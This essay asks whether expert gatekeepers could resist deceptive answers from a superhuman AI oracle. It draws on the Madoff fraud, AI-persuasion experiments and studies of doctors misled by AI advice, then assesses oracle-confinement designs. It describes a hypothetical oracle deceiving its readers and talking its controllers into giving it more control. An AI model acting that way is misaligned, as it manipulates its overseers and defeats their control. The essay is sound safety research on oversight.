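The psychologist Stephen Greenspan had just written *Annals of Gullibility*, a book that covers financial scams and many other kinds of deception, when he lost money in the scheme. He writes that he lost "a good chunk" of his retirement savings. Quartz's *The person who's best at lying to you is you* puts the loss at a third of those savings, and Scientific American puts it at more than half.

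In *Fooled by Ponzi (and Madoff)*, Greenspan describes meeting a financial adviser who was a close friend of his sister and brother-in-law. The adviser could sign people up for a feeder fund that belonged to a respected group of companies. Greenspan liked and trusted the adviser, and he met many of his sister's friends who had done well from the fund for years. A financially knowledgeable friend warned him against investing, but Greenspan put the warning down to the friend's cynicism.

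Greenspan was an expert on gullibility, not on investing, so his case doesn't prove that expertise fails to protect people. Understanding why people are gullible didn't help him work out whether a fund's returns were possible. He admits to "profound ignorance of finance" and says he was too lazy to do anything about it. He usually found someone who knew more and followed their advice, which had worked before.

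Being able to spot every liar wouldn't have helped Greenspan either, because the adviser seems to have believed what he said. The adviser told him he had put all his own money into the fund and had even refinanced his house to invest more. Greenspan isn't sure that anyone mentioned Madoff's name.

The adviser and the executives who ran the feeder funds are better examples of financial experts whom Madoff fooled. Greenspan suggests that they were benefiting too much from the arrangement to consider that it might collapse. This is plausible for executives who earned high pay from it, but the adviser was risking his own home. Overconfidence and a reasonable belief that someone else had already checked may both have contributed.

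Kotz found that the SEC's examinations had reassured investors who were unsure about Madoff, and that Madoff used them as a selling point. Greenspan relied on his adviser, the adviser relied on the fund, and the fund relied on Madoff. Investors who looked to the SEC for an outside opinion were also relying on Madoff, because the SEC had mostly accepted his answers.

Several approvals are much weaker evidence against fraud when they all depend on the same source. Suppose each of four checkers has a 30 percent chance of missing a fraud. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 percent. If the last three accept the first one's conclusion, the chance is still 30 percent. An investor who sees four approvals can't easily tell whether the checkers worked independently.

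### Knowing what to check

Professionals' advantage comes from checking claims independently rather than from judging whether the speaker is honest. Many experiments with thousands of professionals provide strong evidence that they have no special talent for spotting liars. There is less evidence that checking works, but the reason it works is clear. Although Madoff could prepare an answer to almost any question, he couldn't change DTC's records or the published figures for options.

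Independent checking still requires expertise. Someone who knew nothing about options wouldn't have thought to count them, or known how closely the fund should have followed the market. The SEC had the legal power to get the decisive records, but its examination teams had no significant experience verifying investment returns. Its enforcement staff were also relatively inexperienced and, according to Kotz, confused about basic aspects of Madoff's business. Their failure therefore doesn't show that Madoff would have fooled well-qualified specialists who looked carefully.

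The records also have to come from someone other than the suspect. A senior SEC examiner said people running a Ponzi scheme are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records", according to Stabroek News' *Blistering report faults SEC for Madoff misses* (2009). In 1992 the SEC staff knew which records they needed, but they lost most of the benefit by getting them from Madoff.

Finally, professionals have to be willing to spend time on checks that usually turn up nothing. The examiners who never sent their letter to NASD said reviewing the data would have taken too long. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that examiners be required to verify a sample of trades or balances with independent parties whenever an examination involves specific allegations of fraud, however convincing the person under examination seems.

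## Would expert gatekeepers be as vulnerable to a superhuman answerer

The people who exposed Madoff could check his story against records and figures that he didn't control. A gatekeeper reading an oracle's answers might have nothing comparable, and might know far less than the system giving the answers. The research on fraud suggests a pessimistic argument about how an expert would fare:

1. Knowledge and training protect people only weakly once a human fraudster has reached them.
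2. A superhuman oracle that gave deceptive answers could be more persuasive than any human fraudster.
3. Gatekeepers would defend themselves with the same kind of knowledge as fraud victims, in similar conditions.
4. Therefore, expertise would protect gatekeepers only weakly.

The argument doesn't show that an oracle would try to deceive anyone. It concerns what would happen if one did.

The claim about human fraudsters is partly true, but the fraud studies mostly measured financial knowledge with a short quiz, so they are weak evidence about career experts. Comparing gatekeepers to fraud victims is also doubtful, because the two groups face very different conditions. Experiments in which people receive bad advice from an AI system are a more direct test.

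### Human readers in proposals for oracles

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system would affect the world through its answers, because people read them and act on them. A sufficiently knowledgeable and skilled oracle could plausibly talk its controllers into giving it more control. The paper mentions a role-playing game in which the person playing the oracle succeeded surprisingly often, but adds that nobody knows how easily answers alone can manipulate people.

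*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) adds that some answers may be too hard for the reader to verify, so they could serve a purpose the reader doesn't know about. A later survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), lists human oversight among the weaknesses of confining an AI system and reports that researchers don't consider confinement an ideal long-term solution.

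*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that people have some defenses against manipulation by other people, but that a superintelligent system might find strategies unlike any they are prepared for. If so, experience with human deceivers would be of limited use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expects AI to reach superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). These are arguments and forecasts rather than measurements.

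Researchers who test current AI systems on people tend to be more hopeful about selecting or training the reader. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Orson Xu, who led a study of skin diagnosis, argues that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and so catches a bad explanation. A short lesson or warning about AI makes people harder to persuade, according to *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026).

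### How persuasive AI systems already are

There is good evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled humans in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

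The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems also moved people 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers did. In a separate experiment with real money, AI had more than three times the fundraisers' effect on donations to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast and how much it writes. When the researchers slowed one version to human typing speed and had it write messages of about 50 words, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that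 were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The "experts" in this study were the persuaders, and the people they tried to persuade were online survey participants. The results therefore support the claim that AI could be more persuasive than a human fraudster, but they provide little evidence on whether experts are easy to persuade. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is small, and these figures measure AI's advantage over humans, not how far either can shift a specialist's views.

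AI's effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This might help a gatekeeper who can wait before acting, but it doesn't help one who has to act the same day.

It would be risky to extrapolate from political opinions to technical answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results vary widely between studies, possibly because of differences in the subject and in how interactive the exchange is. (A large language model is the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT.)

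### Advisers that were always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested something closer to a gatekeeper's job. In four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

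The third experiment had 420 students. For about half of them, the adviser was right in the first four conversations, and for the rest it was wrong in all four. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser argued for a wrong answer to the question that the student had most confidently answered correctly. The students' average confidence in those answers was 95 percent. The table shows how many of the students who chatted with the adviser switched to the wrong answer.

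| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, students were about as likely to follow an adviser that had misled them four times as one that had always been right. The ten-point difference was not statistically significant. When students received feedback, a bad record cut the adviser's success rate to 21 percent.

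The 67 percent is worrying for a different reason. These students gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of, after seeing proof that the adviser had been right four times. A good record shows that a system can answer correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the next answer is honest. Feedback also didn't show students why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, students who had learned that every answer was false thought honest error was about as likely as an instruction to mislead them.

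Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher had been slightly more accurate on the original questions but were no harder to persuade, and in probability they were if anything easier. People with a greater "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thinking, resisted better, by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation. If that relationship holds at the extremes, choosing a gatekeeper two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2 percent) would lower the adviser's success rate by about eight points. That reduction is useful but small compared with the 46-point difference between a good and a bad record when people received feedback.

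This is weak evidence about real experts. Only 3 percent of the self-ratings were "advanced", and self-ratings are a poor guide to knowledge, as the research on overconfident investors shows. The first three experiments used psychology undergraduates, and nobody earned money for being right. The researchers also chose questions by how sure each person had been, and the person had got about half of them wrong. This largely removed an expert's main advantage, which is getting fewer questions wrong to begin with.

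Knowing the answer did help. The researchers' model estimates that when the AI argued for a falsehood against someone who was initially right, its chance of success was 82 percent if the person was only 50 percent sure and 60 percent if they were 90 percent sure. However, confidence was not a reliable sign of knowledge, since 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

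One could try to protect gatekeepers by giving them answers without arguments. This reduces persuasion, but it also takes away what a careful reader would examine. In the third experiment, a one-line message stating the adviser's answer changed 17 percent of students' minds on the fifth question, compared with 42 percent for a conversation. But conversation also helped students tell truth from falsehood. Among students who got no feedback, an adviser that disagreed with them in the first four conversations persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. The one-line messages persuaded students at about the same low rate whether the answer was true (25 percent) or false (32 percent).

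In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones. On the last question, humans succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing for a falsehood, while AI succeeded 78 and 63 percent of the time. If the gap between truth and falsehood shrinks as persuaders improve, a superhuman persuader might do nearly as well with falsehoods as with the truth. But the difference between the human and AI gaps wasn't statistically significant, so this is only a possibility.

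### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors are a better test because their expertise isn't just self-reported. Several studies have examined how they respond to wrong answers from an AI system. Automation bias means accepting automated advice despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

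| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely to be correct as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. Part of the drop in accuracy from correct to wrong suggestions may reflect the help that correct suggestions gave, so the drop may overstate the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice. But the advice was only a suggested category, so it had little persuasive force.

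Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

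The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent for their reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Only half of their cases contained a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. All the physicians in the trial had taken the course, so it shows that trained physicians remained vulnerable but can't show whether the course helped.

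A dermatology study found that doctors resisted bad advice fairly well unless it appeared to have evidence behind it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with citations to medical sources, and then answered again. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

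Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 (65 percent) of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so those already leaning toward the AI's answer may have been more inclined to see support for it. The errors were ordinary mistakes by a fairly weak model, not attempts to deceive. Still, an oracle far more capable than its readers could presumably easily find evidence that seemed to support an answer, so the physicians' 92 percent success against unsupported errors is probably the less relevant figure.

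Zewe reports that in Xu's study, non-experts tended to trust a language model's explanations of skin diagnoses whether they were right or wrong, while wrong advice did not mislead primary care doctors. The doctors did best when the AI gave a diagnosis without an explanation. But the non-experts judged whether a mole was cancerous, while the doctors had the harder task of listing the diseases that might explain an image, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast came from expertise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites the study as evidence that experienced physicians are more resilient, but notes that nearly all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

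Some clinicians read the evidence correctly but still follow a wrong AI estimate when deciding what to do, so expertise doesn't always protect the decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents (doctors in training) classified breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong risk estimate from an AI. In 19.4 percent of the cases they classified correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed their recommendation to match it.

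### Why feedback may not be enough

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback worked because the researchers told people the right answer. A gatekeeper may see only the results of acting on an oracle's advice, which are harder to interpret. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented drug. An AI system had supposedly labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70 percent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it.

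The doctors saw right away whether each patient recovered, but they still rated the drug as much more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients (69.5 against 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer for both was 50). One reason may be that the doctors' own choices made the labels look correct. They gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56 percent of the others. At those rates, about 65 percent of the first group would recover and 48 percent of the second:

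0.89 × 0.7 + 0.11 × 0.2 ≈ 0.65

0.56 × 0.7 + 0.44 × 0.2 ≈ 0.48

A doctor who compared the two groups' recoveries would have seen a difference that seemed to confirm the labels. To find the error, the doctor would have had to compare only patients who had received the same treatment. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors missed that too.

Because the disease and the drug were fictitious, only skill in learning from results could help the doctors, not medical knowledge. A gatekeeper judging an answer at the edge of human knowledge could be in much the same position. The doctors could have avoided the mistake by choosing at random who got the drug, because then the labels could not have influenced the results they saw.

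### Warnings and lessons about AI

Gatekeepers can expect deception from the start, and Orchinik and Rand tested how much a brief warning about deception helps. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with an AI system that tried to change their views. Some first read that language models can have motives other than giving accurate information, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

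The warning cut the change in people's views by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 59 percent). That was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the AI hadn't moved people very far to begin with. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

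This result is better than most fraud warnings achieve, but people read the warning just before the conversation, and the effect of fraud warnings often fades within weeks or months. Forgetting matters less for gatekeepers, who could see a reminder before every session. A bigger limitation is that the AI argued against people's existing opinions on questions with reasonable arguments on both sides. The experiments therefore measured resistance to persuasion, not the ability to reject bad arguments and accept good ones.

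The type of warning may matter. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and asked them to think critically, but the adviser still changed many minds. Their warning covered only error, whereas Orchinik and Rand also mentioned motives. No experiment has compared the two wordings on the same questions, and people may hold political opinions more firmly than answers about physics.

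Fan and colleagues tested a lesson in which people play a language model being trained. The 274 participants either took the lesson or watched a video about the history of AI. An AI system then asked them to donate to charity, pressed them for money without a good cause, or steered them toward a particular hotel. The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 4 to 65 percent). If half of the untrained people agreed, about 37 percent of the trained people would.

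The lesson seemed to reduce agreement in all three situations, including the charity request, so some of the effect may have been general reluctance. Neither education nor self-rated AI expertise was clearly linked to agreement. As with fraud, a lesson on the specific danger seems to help more than general education.

Doctors may benefit more from help with a particular answer than from general caution. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly divided 72 physicians trained in AI into two groups. Both groups saw ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a colored signal combining ratings from three language models from different families.

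The physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the signal for each case, but physicians could use only the signal to identify which recommendations needed a second look. The signal's usefulness depends on whether the other models avoid the same mistakes, just as several approvals of Madoff's fund were worth little when the approvers all relied on him. Useful second opinions on a superhuman answer would also be harder to find if every available model were weaker than the oracle.

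### How a gatekeeper's position differs from a victim's

Gatekeepers are always exposed to the answerer, so how often they accept deceptive answers matters most. How often they reject honest answers also matters, because a gatekeeper who rejected every answer would never be deceived but would be no use.

Suppose one answer in 100 is deceptive, and gatekeepers wrongly accept 30 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly reject 10 percent of honest ones. Out of 10,000 answers, they would stop 70 deceptions, miss 30 and reject 990 honest answers, or about 14 for every deception stopped. An organization that paid for an oracle would be tempted to ask its gatekeepers to relax, and the gatekeepers might get used to false alarms, as customers do with payment warnings. Greater suspicion alone would lead them to reject even more honest answers.

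Gatekeepers also lose the best defense against fraud, which is never to respond, because the oracle is useful only if they read its answers. They can refuse to act on an answer that nobody can check, but refusing gets harder the more valuable the answer seems. A cure for a serious disease would be much harder to turn down than a call about a suspicious purchase.

In other ways gatekeepers are better placed than victims. They can take their time and consult colleagues. Taking time may protect them if, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, AI persuades mainly by producing claims faster than people can evaluate them. Gatekeepers could also write down their own answer before seeing the oracle's. Zewe reports that people in Xu's study deferred more when they saw the AI's explanation first. This isn't sufficient, since the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had all answered on their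 own first and still abandoned some correct answers.

Unlike fraud victims, whom the fraudster chooses, gatekeepers can be chosen by their employers. Confidence, credentials and self-rated expertise would be poor grounds for the choice. It would be better to give candidates answers with known errors, as the medical trials did, and see who catches the errors without rejecting too many good answers. In Xu's study, the people who did worst without the AI deferred to it most, so unaided skill at the task seems to be a useful sign. But such a test can't include errors that its writers are unable to recognize, and a superhuman system would be most likely to get those errors past the gatekeepers.

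Unlike a fraudster, an oracle also has to deal with the same people again. A fraudster who fails with one target can call the next, but an oracle caught deceiving its gatekeepers may lose their trust for good. How much this helps depends on how many false answers the gatekeepers must accept for a deception to work. Suppose they catch 30 percent of false answers, independently of one another. A deception that requires them to accept five false answers in a row has a 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, chance of going unnoticed. If any one of five false answers is enough, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.3⁵, or more than 99 percent. Gatekeepers are therefore much safer when no single answer can lead to anything irreversible.

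This protection also requires gatekeepers to trust the oracle less after they catch a false answer. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often rejected false claims during the first four conversations, but without feedback they trusted the adviser just as much on the fifth question. Gatekeepers would need a way to confirm that an answer was false, and a rule for responding that doesn't depend on whether the oracle can explain the mistake.

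The most serious problem is that an expert may not know enough to check the answer. A radiologist can catch a misread mammogram because radiologists know how to read them. If an oracle proposes a biological mechanism that no human has thought of, even the best biologist may be in the position of the non-experts in Xu's study, who used the AI's explanation to form an opinion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI advice more often, and that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify.

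The fraud studies give only weak support to the pessimistic conclusion, since gatekeepers have time, preparation and colleagues that most victims lacked. The medical trials are better evidence, and they suggest that experts catch more errors than novices but still accept a substantial share. Those trials involved ordinary errors in subjects the doctors had studied, so a system that deliberately deceived its readers about things they had never studied would probably get more errors accepted.

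### Answers that need no trust in the answerer

For some questions, the reader's susceptibility to persuasion hardly matters, because the reader can check the answer without relying on the answerer's arguments. If an oracle says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can verify this by multiplying the two numbers, which takes less work than finding the factors.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to much harder problems. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from fixed rules. The check works even if a superhuman system wrote the proof and it is too long or strange for any human to follow. The gatekeeper still has to trust the checker, but it is a much smaller and better understood program than the oracle. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* studies mathematical software partly as a step toward safer oracles,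 and warns that flaws in the design of a mathematical oracle could still leave its user open to manipulation.

Gatekeepers still need expertise for one step: checking that the formal statement means what they think it does. Suppose someone asks for proof that a program never deletes a customer's files, and the oracle returns a valid proof that it never deletes files from one particular folder. The checker would accept that proof. An expert can compare the statement with the original question, which is usually far easier than following the proof. The expert can also write the statement before the oracle sees the problem.

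Other designs limit the oracle's answers or its incentives. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* describes a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people already believe to be safe. A hospital might ask it which of ten approved drugs to study first. The paper also describes a "counterfactual" oracle, whose operators are certain to shut it down before anyone reads its answer, so it has no incentive to influence the reader. Both designs depend less on the gatekeeper's judgment, but the low-bandwidth oracle can't suggest an answer that isn't on its list.

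Many important questions have no quick check. No one can yet turn "Is this drug safe over 20 years?" or "Will this policy prevent a war?" into a statement for a proof checker. Experiments can test some of these answers without trusting the oracle, but they may take years, and gatekeepers would have to decide whether to act before the results arrive.
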